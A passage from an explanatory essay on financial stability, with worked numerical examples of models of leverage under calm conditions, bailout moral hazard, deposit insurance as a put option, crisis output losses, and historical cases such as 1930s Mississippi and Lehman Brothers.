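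The model also doesn't prove that people would be better off with more outside risk. In normal times, total welfare equals the value of all the machines. With outside risk of 1%, a machine is worth about 1.11, or 7% less than the 1.2 it would be worth if experts could fund themselves freely. That shortfall measures the harm from limits on funding, not the harm from low outside risk.

A regulator should not necessarily respond by simply forcing leverage down. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's experiments, crude leverage limits often reduced welfare because they left more machines with households and depressed prices and investment. Strict limits on dividends made crises rarer but more severe. When outside risk was 0.1%, giving experts new equity whenever they were nearly wiped out raised welfare considerably at little cost to households. The policy had to replace enough equity to stop the fall,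 because too little would act like a reduction in outside risk and the fire sales would remain.

There is still a case for intervening because each expert ignores how its own sales hurt the others. In their 2011 draft, Brunnermeier and Sannikov give this as a reason experts may hold too little equity. The model also leaves out workers who lose their jobs in a financial crisis, so it may understate the damage.

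*Risky low-volatility environments and the stability paradox* (Mendo, 2020) gets closer to the slogan by adding panics to a similar model. When outside volatility falls, ordinary fluctuations shrink, or at least don't grow, because the extra leverage doesn't outweigh the direct benefit. But the economy becomes more exposed to collapse. A panic can bankrupt the experts only if they couldn't repay their debts at the price households would pay for their machines. If that price is a third below the current one, only experts with leverage above 3 are at risk. Lower volatility increases the exposure by raising both leverage and the current price. Everyone in the model knows that panics can happen, but the danger makes experts and households equally reluctant to own machines, so it doesn't shift machines away from the experts or lower the price beforehand.

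*Tackling the volatility paradox*, a study of firms in 50 countries, reports evidence that supports key predictions of recent models in this field.

### Learning from a run of good outcomes

*A reconsideration of Minsky's financial instability hypothesis* (Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues, 2015) assumes that banks and their lenders have to learn from experience how risky the economy is, whereas the experts in the other models already know. Of these models, it is the closest to Minsky's own account, and it doesn't require anyone to forget the past or reason badly.

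An earlier version, *Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis and the Leverage Cycle* (2011), contains a worked example. The chance of a good outcome each period is either 90% or 29%, and nobody knows which. At the start, everyone gives an 88% chance to the better case. They then update by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to whichever case made the latest outcome more likely:

new belief in the better case = 0.88 × 0.90 / (0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.29) ≈ 0.96

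One good outcome therefore raises their estimate of the probability that the next will be good from 0.82 to 0.87, while one bad outcome lowers it from 0.82 to 0.59.

Banks can invest in a safer project that turns 1 into 1.37 in good times and 0.78 in bad times, or in a riskier one that returns 1.89 in good times and 0.19 in bad times. Lenders see what the banks choose and charge an interest rate that covers the default they expect, so that 1 + *r* = 1 / (expected share repaid). The loan rates in the table follow from this formula, and the amounts lost are scaled so that each bank starts with capital of 1.5.

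| | At the start | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of a good outcome next | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Share of money in the riskier project | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Loan rate | 10.0% | 8.9% | 11.0% |
| Change in borrowing | | +177% | −17% |
| Share of debt in default if the next outcome is bad | 52% | 64% | 24% |
| Amount lost in that case | 2.35 | 8.02 | 0.93 |

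When optimism rises by five percentage points, the banks almost triple their borrowing and put most of the money into a project they had avoided. Lenders know this but still charge a lower rate because they think default has become less likely. If the next outcome is bad, lenders lose more than eight times as much as they would after two bad outcomes in a row.

Whether the banks were too optimistic depends on which case is true. If the real chance of a good outcome is 90%, their belief of 87% was slightly too pessimistic, and the crash was bad luck that hit a heavily indebted system. If the real chance is 29%, they were badly wrong. A crash after a boom therefore doesn't by itself show that lenders were too optimistic.

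The example has weaknesses as evidence for Minsky. It uses one good outcome to represent years of prosperity, and Bhattacharya and colleagues chose numbers that gave reasonable interest rates and default levels. The results are sensitive to those numbers: when they raised the higher probability by 1%, the riskier project's share after a good outcome rose from 65% to 76%. People's beliefs also approach the truth if they observe outcomes for long enough, so the mechanism should be strongest where the record is short, as with a new kind of loan, or where the economy has recently changed.

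Limiting total borrowing didn't reduce defaults in this model, because banks moved money out of the safer project to keep funding the riskier one. A limit on riskier investments relative to borrowing worked better. Credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay) were a poor warning sign because they fell as the danger grew.

### When nobody checks the collateral

Calm can also reduce what lenders know. *Collateral Crises* (Gorton and Ordonez, 2012) starts by asking why the crisis of 2007–09 was so severe when losses on top-rated subprime bonds were so small. Investors had bought $1.9 trillion of these bonds, backed by American subprime mortgages issued between 2004 and 2007, and by February 2011 the bonds had lost only 0.17% of their principal. Yet Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve chairman during the crisis, testified that 12 of the 13 most important American financial institutions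 had been at risk of failing within a week or two. The loss figure leaves out later losses, and government support may have kept it down, but it still looks small compared with the crisis.

In their model, a firm borrows an amount *K* and pledges land as collateral. The land is good with probability *p* and otherwise worthless, and a lender can find out which by paying a cost γ. The firm's project succeeds with probability *w*, in which case the firm repays and the quality of the land doesn't matter. A lender who skips the check loses out only if the project fails and the land is bad. Skipping it therefore makes sense as long as

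(1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*) × *K* < γ

Suppose a loan of 100 has a 90% chance of success and checking the land costs the lender 2. If 90% of land is good, checking saves the lender an average of 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, so it isn't worthwhile. If news lowers the share of good land to 70%, checking saves 3 and becomes worthwhile. The firm can then accept the check and lose the loan if its land is bad, or reduce the loan to 67 so that checking is no longer worthwhile. Lending falls either way. But lending would not have changed if the news had lowered the share only to 81%, so two pieces of bad news of similar size can have very different effects.

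Good times make the system more vulnerable because old knowledge goes out of date. The quality of each plot changes occasionally, and without new checks, lenders gradually come to regard all plots as average. Suppose everyone knows which 90 of 100 firms have good land. Those 90 borrow 100 each, 9,000 in total, and the other ten get nothing. Years later, nobody knows whose land is good, so all 100 firms borrow and lending reaches 10,000. This boom is useful because the ten extra firms also have productive projects.

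If two in every nine good plots then turn bad and nobody knows which, each of the 90 firms in the well-informed economy can still borrow 90 without a check, and lending falls by 10%, to 8,100. In the uninformed economy, each of the 100 firms can borrow only 67, so lending falls by a third, to 6,700, which is less than if lenders had kept their knowledge current.

Lenders let their information about land used as collateral go out of date because each pays the full cost of a check, while much of the benefit goes to later lenders against the same land. Gorton and Ordonez conclude that a planner who cared about the whole economy would check more often than private lenders do, but would not always eliminate the fragility, since that would mean giving up some of the boom.

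Once checking becomes worthwhile, each trader also has to worry that the other side has already checked. *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2021) studies the same problem. In its model, traders respond to bad public news by trading less than the collateral is worth on average, which makes the original shock larger.

### Does anyone have to be wrong?

None of these models relies on a bailout or the hope of one, so removing every guarantee would not remove the problem they describe. They differ in whether anyone has to be mistaken for the larger crashes to occur, which affects what a regulator could usefully do.

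The risk-limit example depends on somebody mistaking volatility for a measure of all risk, so pointing out the mistake, or basing the limit on a fixed large loss, would help. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model and in Mendo's, everybody already understands the danger, so a warning would change nothing. Gorton and Ordonez's lenders know what the average plot of land is worth but not what each particular plot is worth, and they can only find out through costly checks. Bhattacharya and colleagues' banks may be too optimistic, but a regulator with the same evidence couldn't tell whether they are.

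In all of these models, the calm comes from good luck or a safer world, not from a central bank. A critic who uses them against stabilization must also argue that policy removes small shocks but leaves large ones possible. If policy also reliably stopped the large ones, as full insurance nearly does in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, higher leverage would do much less harm.

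## The argument that expected rescues encourage risk-taking

The moral hazard argument depends on an expected rescue, whereas Minsky's depends on a period of calm. A bank may even have more reason to gamble in bad years, because its owners have less of their own money to lose. It may take bets that lose money on average even if the owners, the depositors and the government all know the exact odds.

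### A losing bet that pays the owners

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, insured deposits of 98 and equity of 2. It can make a bet that gains 10 or loses 20 with equal chance. The bet loses 5 on average, so an investor who had to bear the whole result would turn it down.

| | Assets | Owed to depositors | Owners' equity | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 100 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| The bet wins | 110 | 98 | 12 | 0 |
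| The bet loses | 80 | 98 | 0 | 18 |
| Average with the bet | 95 | 98 | 6 | 9 |

The bet raises the owners' expected equity from 2 to 6, a gain of 4, while the insurer expects to lose 9. The difference of 5 is the bet's overall expected loss.

Owners of any heavily indebted company face a similar temptation, because they can't lose more than they put in. Normally their lenders have a reason to stop them. Uninsured depositors who knew about the bet could get at most 110 if it won and 80 if it lost. That averages 95, so no interest rate could compensate them for leaving 98 in the bank. With insurance, they get their 98 either way and have no reason to object.

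The owners' stake also matters. With equity of 20, they would bear the entire loss, and the bet would reduce their expected equity from 20 to 15. They gain from this bet only if they start with less than 10, which is one reason governments that insure deposits also require banks to hold equity. Owners may also want to protect future profits. If staying in business is worth more than 8 to the owners of the bank with equity of 2, they will refuse the bet, since losing it would close the bank. The argument is therefore most convincing for banks with little equity and poor prospects.

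### Why a guarantee is a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, which protects its holder if the market price falls. Deposit insurance works the same way. When the bet loses, the insurer takes over assets worth 80 and makes sure depositors get 98, as if the bank had sold it the assets for 98. The put pays 18 in that case and nothing if the bet wins, so it is worth 9 on average.

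Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, used this similarity to put a price on the guarantee. As the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains, the cost follows from the standard formula for pricing options, whose inputs include the value and volatility of the bank's assets. For a guarantee that lasts one year, with assets *A*, deposits *D* in today's money and volatility σ, the formula is

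value of the guarantee = *D* × N(σ/2 − *m*) − *A* × N(−σ/2 − *m*), where *m* = ln(*A*/*D*)/σ

Here N(*z*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. For the bank with assets of 100 and deposits of 98, the guarantee is worth about 0.16 if volatility is 2%, 0.78 if it is 4% and 3.0 if it is 10%. Doubling volatility from 2% to 4% makes the guarantee almost five times as valuable. If the bank had deposits of 88 instead, the guarantee would be worth less than 0.01 at 4% volatility.

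A bank that pays the same premium regardless of risk can therefore increase the value of its guarantee by taking more risk. An insurer could remove this incentive by charging for the risk, but it would have to detect the bet in time to price it. A fair premium for the bet in the example would be 9, more than the owners stand to gain. Banks that merely expect a bailout usually have no contract and pay no premium, so they pay nothing extra for taking more risk.

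### Why banks may take the same risk together

A deposit insurer can close one bank and leave the others alone, but an interest-rate cut affects everyone, so a central bank has reason to use it as a rescue only if many banks are in trouble. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) shows how this can make it profitable for banks to take the same risk. The model is algebraic, but numbers that satisfy its assumptions make it easier to follow.

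Ten banks each have 30 of their own money to invest in projects. There is a 60% chance that all goes well and a 40% chance of a crisis, in which each bank must pay the full cost of its projects a second time or lose them. Lenders can then count on getting back only 75 for every 100 a bank spends, so at normal interest rates the bank has to provide the other 25 itself.

The projects also produce safe cash, equal to 25% of their cost, in time for a crisis. A careful bank keeps this cash free and can afford projects worth 75. A risky bank promises the cash to short-term lenders, which lets it borrow more at the start and invest 100. In a crisis it has no cash left and loses all its projects, unless the central bank cuts interest rates so far that lenders will advance 100 in return for 75 later. This rate cut also represents cheap loans and debt guarantees.

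If owners keep 50 for every 100 of projects they complete, their expected payoffs are:

| | Central bank cuts rates in a crisis | Central bank does not cut rates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful bank | 45 | 37.5 |
| Risky bank | 50 | 30 |

The central bank must decide whether a cut is worthwhile. Saving one risky bank's projects is worth 40 to its owners, borrowers and workers and costs savers 25 in lost interest, a net gain of 15. But suppose low rates also do harm of 100 elsewhere, for instance by funding bad projects, however many banks need help. If three banks are risky, the gain is only 45 and the central bank lets them fail. If all ten are risky, the gain is 150 and it cuts rates. (This leaves out the cheaper borrowing that careful banks would also enjoy.)

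Each bank's best choice therefore depends on the others. If the other nine are careful, there will be no rescue, and a bank earns 37.5 by being careful and 30 by taking the risk. If the other nine take the risk, there will be a rescue, and a bank earns 45 by being careful and 50 by taking the risk. Farhi and Tirole also let banks choose when they are likely to get into trouble, and the banks all choose the same time. Under standard finance theory, they would choose different times, because an asset that does well when others do badly is especially valuable.

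The central bank would like to promise not to cut rates, because the model puts welfare at 300 with ten careful banks and at 260 with ten risky banks and a rescue. But once all ten banks have taken the risk and run out of cash, cutting rates would bring a gain of 150 and harm of only 100. The banks can work this out, so they don't believe the promise. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out later.

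Farhi and Tirole propose requiring banks to hold enough cash, or equivalently limiting their short-term debt. In the example, if every bank had to keep 25 in cash for each 100 of projects, none would need rescuing. Unless the failure of a large bank does disproportionate harm, breaking up the banks would not help, because a hundred small banks with the same total risk would create the same pressure to cut rates. Subsidizing banks to hold cash would backfire by letting them grow. If regulation is costly, the authorities should concentrate it on the banks they would be most tempted to save.

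The model shows that banks can profit from taking risks together, but it doesn't predict that they always will. All banks being careful is also a stable outcome if everyone expects the central bank to be tough. In the basic version the chance of a crisis is fixed, so the expected rescue makes crises more damaging but no more frequent. Farhi and Tirole add that low rates can make later crises more likely, both by encouraging new short-term debt and by showing that the central bank will give in. *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) later found signs of a collective guarantee in option prices from 2007–09.

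Banks may also copy each other because of how governments deal with failures. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, point out that when only a few banks fail, the survivors can buy them, but when many fail, the regulator is better off bailing out some or all of them. Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing. If their risks are independent, there is a 9% chance that the first survives and the second fails, which lets the first buy its rival cheaply, and a 1% chance that both fail. If they make identical loans, they always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises to 10%. By copying its rival, the first bank gives up a 9% chance of a cheap purchase for an extra 9% chance of a bailout, so it benefits if the bailout is worth more than the purchase.

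A supervisor who looked at each bank separately would notice nothing, because each still has a 10% chance of failing. In this model small banks have the stronger incentive to copy others, whereas the "too big to fail" problem mainly concerns large ones. In later work that Farhi and Tirole summarize, Acharya and Yorulmazer suggest subsidizing healthy banks to take over failed ones. During a crisis this has similar effects to a bailout, but beforehand it gives banks a reason to differ from one another, because only surviving banks can collect the subsidy.

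### The central-bank put

The central-bank put is the expectation that a central bank will ease policy when asset prices fall far enough. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 130 or 50 next year, so its average value is 90. If investors believe that the central bank won't let the share fall below 75, they expect an average of 102.5 and will pay more for it.

The best-known version, the "Greenspan put", is named after Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006. In October 1987, two months after he took over, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 23% in a day. The Fed offered banks credit and cut short-term interest rates. Mullin (2023) traces the idea to this episode in *The Fed, the Stock Market, and the "Greenspan Put"*, though the phrase seems to have come later. Barry Popik's *Greenspan Put (Fed Put)* lists early uses, including a February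 2000 article on the website TheStreet. The Economist and Barron's wrote soon afterwards that Wall Street had begun using the term after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998. The Fed had cut rates that autumn and encouraged private lenders to rescue the fund.

When the Fed cut rates again in January 2001, the Financial Times declared the Greenspan put official. But American shares went on falling until late 2002. A real put obliges someone to buy at a set price, and investors relying on the Fed had no such guarantee. Mullin reports that most economists and policymakers don't think the Fed has ever had a policy of protecting shareholders. In their view, it responds to falling share prices because they may signal or cause a weaker economy.

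Investors might still act on the belief. Miller, Weller and Zhang (2001), in *Moral Hazard and the US Stock Market*, model investors who are certain that the Fed will stop shares falling more than 25% below their last peak. In the model, shares are overvalued by 29% at the peak, and by about 53% when dividends are halfway between their peak level and the level at which investors expect the Fed to act. The overvaluation is smaller if investors have doubts. Miller and colleagues call the belief mistaken because the Fed can stop a panic but can't make up for poor company profits, so the put "will not exist when it comes to be exercised".

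Part of a rise in share prices could be justified, however. Miller and colleagues calculate that if the Fed could prevent a crisis that halves dividends and occurs once every fifty years on average, shareholders could reasonably accept a yearly return up to 4 percentage points lower. The investors in their model go wrong by treating protection from panics as protection from all large losses, whereas in the example of the bank's bet, nobody makes a mistake and the insurer does pay.

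Defenders of the Fed also distinguish a put for the whole market from a bailout of one firm. In a 2007 speech, William Poole, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, argued that a more stable economy doesn't protect people "who invest in failed strategies" (quoted in Calculated Risk, 2007, *Fed's Poole*). Suppose two companies borrow to build factories, and only one factory makes anything customers want. A rate cut may help both companies, but the owners of the bad factory still do worse, so they had a reason to choose a better project. Bailing out their company would have weakened that reason.

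Poole's argument applies well to a mistake that one firm makes alone, but less well to a risk that many firms share. In Farhi and Tirole's model, the rate cut is available to everyone but gives the most help to the banks with the most short-term debt, and banks take on that debt because they expect the cut. In other models, including one in *Moral Hazard Misconceptions* (Bornstein and Lorenzoni, 2018), easing in a crisis need not encourage excessive borrowing.

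### When creditors stop watching

In *The Quiet Accumulation*, an August 2026 essay for Freedom Frequency, the Hoover Institution economist Ross Levine rejects the idea that moral hazard at least gives the public higher returns in exchange for more risk. One of his reasons is that a protected bank may take bets that lose money on average.

Levine puts more weight on private scrutiny. Lenders, boards and trading partners who could lose money watch a bank's controls and lending standards as well as its riskiest bets. If they expect a rescue, they watch all of these less closely. Levine expects the bank to be run less well in general and to lend to weaker projects, which slows economic growth even without a crisis. The potential harm is therefore much broader than in the option model, where the bank's managers are perfectly competent. His argument is also harder to test, because a bank can be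 badly run for many reasons.

Levine argues that a government that promises to cover more losses needs stronger private scrutiny and public oversight, and that the United States has spent the past year widening the safety net while weakening both. *Again?* (Levine, 2026), a set of slides from May, lists examples of weaker oversight, including new limits on bank supervisors, plans to cut their numbers by roughly 30%, and a steep drop in enforcement by the body that oversees auditors.

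Levine's evidence for a wider safety net is less firm. He cites a proposal to insure some business accounts for up to $10 million and a policy that makes it easier to put hard-to-sell private investments in retirement accounts. The retirement policy guarantees nothing, but he thinks a future government would feel pressure to rescue the savers, as the Treasury did in 2008 when it guaranteed money market funds. He may be right about the pressure, but an unwritten guarantee can change behavior only if investors expect a rescue, and the slides don't show that they do.

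### The 2025 change to the leverage ratio

Levine's first detailed example is a capital rule for the eight largest American banking groups. Most capital rules require more equity for riskier assets. This one, the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, instead sets a minimum for high-quality capital, mostly equity, as a share of all assets and some other commitments, whatever their risk. The minimum had been 5% for each group as a whole and 6% for its insured banks.

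In November 2025, regulators lowered both figures. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025), the insured banks now need no more than 4%. Each banking group needs 3% plus an extra amount that depends on how important it is to the financial system. The rule took effect on 1 April 2026, though banks could adopt it from January.

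The regulators' main reason also concerns incentives. Suppose a bank earns 0.1 on a government bond worth 100 and 1 on a risky loan of 100. If both need 5 of capital, the bank has reason to drop the bond and make the loan. In the Federal Reserve staff memo *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*, Aiken, Hewko and colleagues (2025) explain that the ratio was meant to be a backstop to the risk-based rules but had often become the rule that limited the large banks. They feared that this discouraged banks from trading US government bonds, which could make that market work less smoothly in times of stress.

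Some commenters said the proposal would weaken the banks without helping the bond market. The staff accept that banks could increase their leverage by taking risks that the risk-based rules miss. Higher leverage would make the bet in the earlier example more attractive. An insured bank with assets of 100 would gain 2 on average from the bet if its equity were 6, and 3 if its equity were 4. A risk-based rule could prevent this by requiring more equity for the bet, but only if it accounted for the danger. A required ratio that ignores risk has the advantage of not falling when a quiet market makes assets look safer than they are. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who dissented from the change, said in a speech that it made the ratio a less effective backstop (Federal Reserve, 2026).

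The two sides also emphasize different figures. According to Levine's slides, the rule cuts capital by more than $200 billion, mostly in the insured banks. Aiken and colleagues estimate that requirements fall by $219 billion for those banks but by only $13 billion, or less than 2%, for the groups that own them. Other rules keep almost all the capital inside the groups, so shareholders can't simply take it out. The $13 billion figure is therefore the better guide to how much the owners still have at stake. The $219 billion figure matters more to the deposit insurer, because capital moved to another subsidiary is no longer in the insured bank to absorb its losses.

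## The case for stopping financial crises early

Critics of rescues worry mainly about the next crisis, but defenders of stabilization reply that the current one may leave a country poorer for decades. They can also cite cases in which a central bank refused to help, and models in which the promise of a rescue makes banks more careful.

### How much a crisis costs

In early 2009, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers expected the American economy to grow unusually fast after the recession and return to its pre-crisis trend in 2011. Instead, growth averaged 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2017, compared with 2.7% from 2000 to 2007. Cerra and Saxena (2017) argue in *Booms, Crises, and Recoveries* that the forecast relied on a rebound that, on average, doesn't occur.

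Suppose a country's output is 100 and normally grows by 2% a year. A crisis cuts it to 90, and growth then returns to 2%. Output gets back to 100 after a little over five years, but without the crisis it would have been about 111 by then. Unless the country grows faster than 2% for a while, it stays 10% poorer than it would have been.

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found lasting losses of output after financial crises in a sample of 190 countries. The losses averaged about 5% after a balance-of-payments crisis (in which a country runs short of foreign currency), 10% after a banking crisis, and 15% when both happened together.

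Other researchers disagree about the size of the loss. Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, criticized the statistical method, but their own method still gave a loss of around 10% with little sign of recovery. Estimates for richer countries tend to be lower. *The Effect of Financial Crises on Potential Output*, an OECD working paper, put the permanent loss at 1.5 to 2.4%, and at nearly 4% for deep crises. Romer and Romer (2017), in *New Evidence on the Aftermath of Financial Crises in Advanced Countries*, found that losses were persistent but moderate on average, and varied widely between crises.

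Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, add up how far output falls below its pre-crisis trend over a crisis's first four years. In high-income countries, the median loss is about 32% of one year's output, an average of roughly 8% a year. In other countries, it is about 11% over the four years. They warn that the banking crisis may not have caused the whole loss, since other shocks often hit at the same time. The estimates also depend on how they project the trend, so a boom that raised output before the crisis could exaggerate the loss.

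*Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, cites an estimate that the slump after 2008 lowered potential output in 23 countries by an average of 8.4%. The causes are hard to separate. American productivity growth may have slowed before the crisis, which would explain part of the weak recovery, but Cerra and colleagues doubt that this explains the similar pattern in so many other countries. They list several ways a slump can do lasting harm, including lost skills among the unemployed and cuts in companies' investment and research. Some economists have modeled the opposite effect, in which a recession closes uncompetitive firms and frees resources for better uses. If the cross-country averages are right, that benefit is usually too small to make up for the damage.

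Small crises also do harm. *Regional Financial Crises* (Hoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used records for American states from 1863 to 2022 to study local banking trouble. A year after such trouble, a state's output was about 4% lower, and the loss was similar when the country as a whole was not in crisis. Neighboring states suffered too. Some of these banks may have failed because the local economy was already in decline, so the 4% is probably not all due to the banks. Even so, the finding is a reason to doubt that small crises can teach caution without doing much damage.

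The best evidence that policy can reduce these losses comes from comparing countries with and without room to act. Romer and Romer (2017), in *Why Some Times Are Different*, found that output fell by less than 1% after a crisis if a country could both loosen monetary policy and afford more government borrowing, and by almost 10% if it could do neither. Countries with room to act may be better governed in other ways, but they also used both tools more aggressively, as one would expect if the tools were helping. Governments therefore have a reason to preserve some of that room, since a country that uses it on small crises may have none left for a large one.

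### The "liquidation" advice of 1929–33

A famous statement of the opposite policy comes from *The Memoirs of Herbert Hoover* (Hoover, 1952). Hoover recalled that his Treasury secretary, Andrew Mellon, wanted to let the slump run after the crash of 1929. Workers, farmers, shareholders and property owners would take their losses, and "enterprising people" would pick up the wreckage from less competent ones. Hoover rejected the advice. The evidence for his account is weak, since Mellon's public statements don't confirm it.

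During the Great Depression, the Federal Reserve did very little to stop prices and the money supply from falling. According to DeLong (1990), in *"Liquidation" Cycles*, it behaved as if the depression were unavoidable and "best endured". DeLong describes this as a common view among economists at the time, including Friedrich Hayek and Joseph Schumpeter. He thinks the view was carefully worked out and may hold some truth in other periods, but was inadequate to the Depression. White, in *Did Hayek and Robbins Deepen the Great Depression?*, disputes the link between these economists and the Fed. He instead attributes the Fed's inaction to the real bills doctrine, which held that a shrinking economy needs less credit and that the central bank should supply less.

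The Federal Reserve's regional banks did not all agree on how freely to lend in a panic, and this created something close to an experiment in Mississippi, where the border between two Federal Reserve districts runs through the middle of the state. The Atlanta Fed served the south and lent freely in panics. The St. Louis Fed served the north and followed the real bills doctrine, and its directors opposed anything that would delay "the necessary process of liquidation". It required banks to put up $2 of their most liquid assets as security for every $1 they borrowed. In the fall of 1930, depositors across Mississippi rushed to withdraw their money. The St. Louis Fed kept to its policy until July 1931, when it began to lend more freely.

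The table uses counts of Mississippi banks from Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*.

| Part of Mississippi | Banks in July 1930 | July 1931 | Change | July 1933 | Change since 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South (Atlanta Fed) | 127 | 114 | −10% | 97 | −15% |
| North (St. Louis Fed) | 167 | 136 | −19% | 115 | −15% |

The north lost banks almost twice as fast as the south during the year of the panic, and at the same rate after St. Louis changed its policy. These figures include mergers as well as failures. They also leave out the year before the panic, when the south lost 10% of its banks and the north only 1%, so perhaps the south's weakest banks had already gone. Richardson and Troost therefore accounted for each bank's finances and local conditions, and still concluded that emergency lending would have helped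 banks survive. Lending and trade also fell less in the south.

Two related studies also support early intervention. Jalil's *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression* (2012) compares counties along the border of the Atlanta Fed's district and finds that the Atlanta Fed's policies reduced bank suspensions by 32 to 48%. *Arresting Banking Panics*, by Carlson, Mitchener and Richardson, describes a 1929 panic in Florida after the government destroyed citrus groves because of a fruit fly infestation. Runs spread to Tampa, and the Atlanta Fed stopped them by rushing cash to the banks.

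One detail from Mississippi gives the liquidationists some support. Wholesale trade later shrank most where banks had failed in the 1930 panic. Failures at other times, or because of bad loans, had little or no connection with the decline in trade. This suggests that the harm came mainly from panic closing banks that could have survived, but it doesn't show that a central bank should keep hopeless banks open.

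Emergency lending can prevent a crisis if it comes early, but only under specific conditions. Baron, Laeven and colleagues (2025), in *Permanent Capital Losses after Banking Crises*, found that most bank losses in crises come from loans that really have gone bad, and that emergency lending after large losses does little to restore banks' value. Laeven and Valencia think early lending did prevent a crisis in March 2023, when customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, nearly a quarter of its deposits. The authorities closed the bank but protected all its depositors, and the Fed offered other banks loans on easy terms. The runs did not become a systemic crisis, although nobody can know whether they would have without these measures.

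### Lehman Brothers

In March 2008, the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take over the investment bank Bear Stearns. Six months later, Lehman Brothers was in similar trouble. Officials spent the weekend of 13–14 September looking for a buyer but found none, and the Fed did not lend Lehman enough to keep it open. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, with assets of $639 billion.

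On Tuesday, 16 September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that held $785 million of Lehman's debt, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of the usual dollar. Investors then pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds, which companies relied on for short-term loans. Also on Tuesday, the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The Treasury guaranteed money market funds on Friday, and Congress approved a $700 billion rescue program on 3 October. Unemployment rose from 6.1% that September to 10% in October 2009.

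Defenders of stabilization see this as the consequence of letting a large firm fail. Lehman is a less clean test than Mississippi, because the recession had begun in December 2007, house prices were already falling, and Lehman's losses would not have disappeared if the government had saved it. Its creditors also had some reason to expect help. The economist Russ Roberts, quoted in the blog post *Russ Roberts on moral hazard*, points out that creditors got back everything they were owed in all the big failures except Lehman's. Part of the shock may therefore have come from the government abandoning a policy that investors had learned to rely on.

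Officials including Fed chair Ben Bernanke and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson later said they had no lawful way to save Lehman. The Fed could lend to an investment bank in an emergency, but only against satisfactory security, and they said Lehman didn't have enough. The government had no general power to buy shares in a failing firm until Congress acted in October. The economist Laurence Ball disputed their account in a 2018 book, concluding from Lehman's accounts that it had enough collateral for the loan it needed. If Bernanke and Paulson are right, Lehman's failure is an argument for giving the authorities wider powers before a crisis, whereas Ball's conclusion implies that they already had the power to save the firm and did damage by not using it.

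### When a rescue makes banks more careful

Even without moral hazard, a bank's owners may take risks because they don't expect the bank to last. *Bank Bailouts* (Levy Yeyati and Cordella, 1999; published as an article in 2003) shows that the right kind of rescue can reduce this risk-taking.

Suppose a bank earns its owners one unit of profit a year. Each year there is a 5% chance that a severe recession will close it and a 5% chance that something else will. Leaving interest aside, the owners can expect about 10 more years of profit. They are offered a gamble that pays 1.5 units now but adds ten percentage points to this year's chance of failure. Their expected loss is a tenth of their future profits, or 1 unit, so they take the gamble. If the central bank promises to save the bank in severe recessions, the owners can expect about 20 more years of profit. The expected loss from the same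 gamble rises to 2 units, so they turn it down.

Levy Yeyati and Cordella call this the value effect. It depends on the central bank committing in advance to rescue banks only after events they didn't cause, such as a recession. If the owners expected a rescue whatever the reason for failure, they would lose nothing by gambling. They must also keep their bank, or at least much of its value, after a rescue. Rescues that pay the creditors but wipe out the shareholders, as several did in 2008, give owners no extra future profits to protect.

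*Bailouts and systemic insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2019) shows that a bank may also neglect its own loans because it could fail anyway if other banks do. Suppose that checking borrowers properly costs a bank 4 and raises the chance that its loans do well from 60% to 90%. The owners get 20 if the bank survives, but even a bank with good loans has a 50% chance of collapsing because others fail. Checking then gains the owners only 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3, which is less than it costs, so the bank doesn't check. If a bailout of the other banks removes the danger of contagion, checking gains the owners 6 and becomes worthwhile.

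The benefit disappears if owners receive too much when their bank fails. If a bailout also gave them 10 when their own loans went bad, they would gain only 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3 by checking. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski find that this insurance effect matters more when contagion is likely and bailed-out owners receive little. Their 2014 draft recommends reducing what owners receive, which may work better than making bailouts difficult.

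*Moral Hazard Misconceptions* questions the usual complaint about the "Greenspan put" by distinguishing borrowing more from borrowing too much. Suppose a household borrows during a boom and has to cut its spending by 20 in a crisis. Local businesses lose 20 in sales, a loss the household had no reason to consider when it took out the loan. Households therefore borrow too much without help from the central bank. If the central bank cuts rates and keeps total spending up, the businesses don't lose those sales. Households may borrow more because they expect the cut, but in some of the paper's examples their borrowing no longer harms others in this way, so there is less need to restrain it beforehand.

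This result holds only if the central bank can stabilize spending and asset prices after a crash. It would weaken if low rates did serious damage elsewhere, as Farhi and Tirole assume. All three theories show only that a rescue can reduce risk-taking or make it less harmful. Estimating how often that happens requires studies of actual bailouts.

### Raising rates in a boom or cleaning up afterwards

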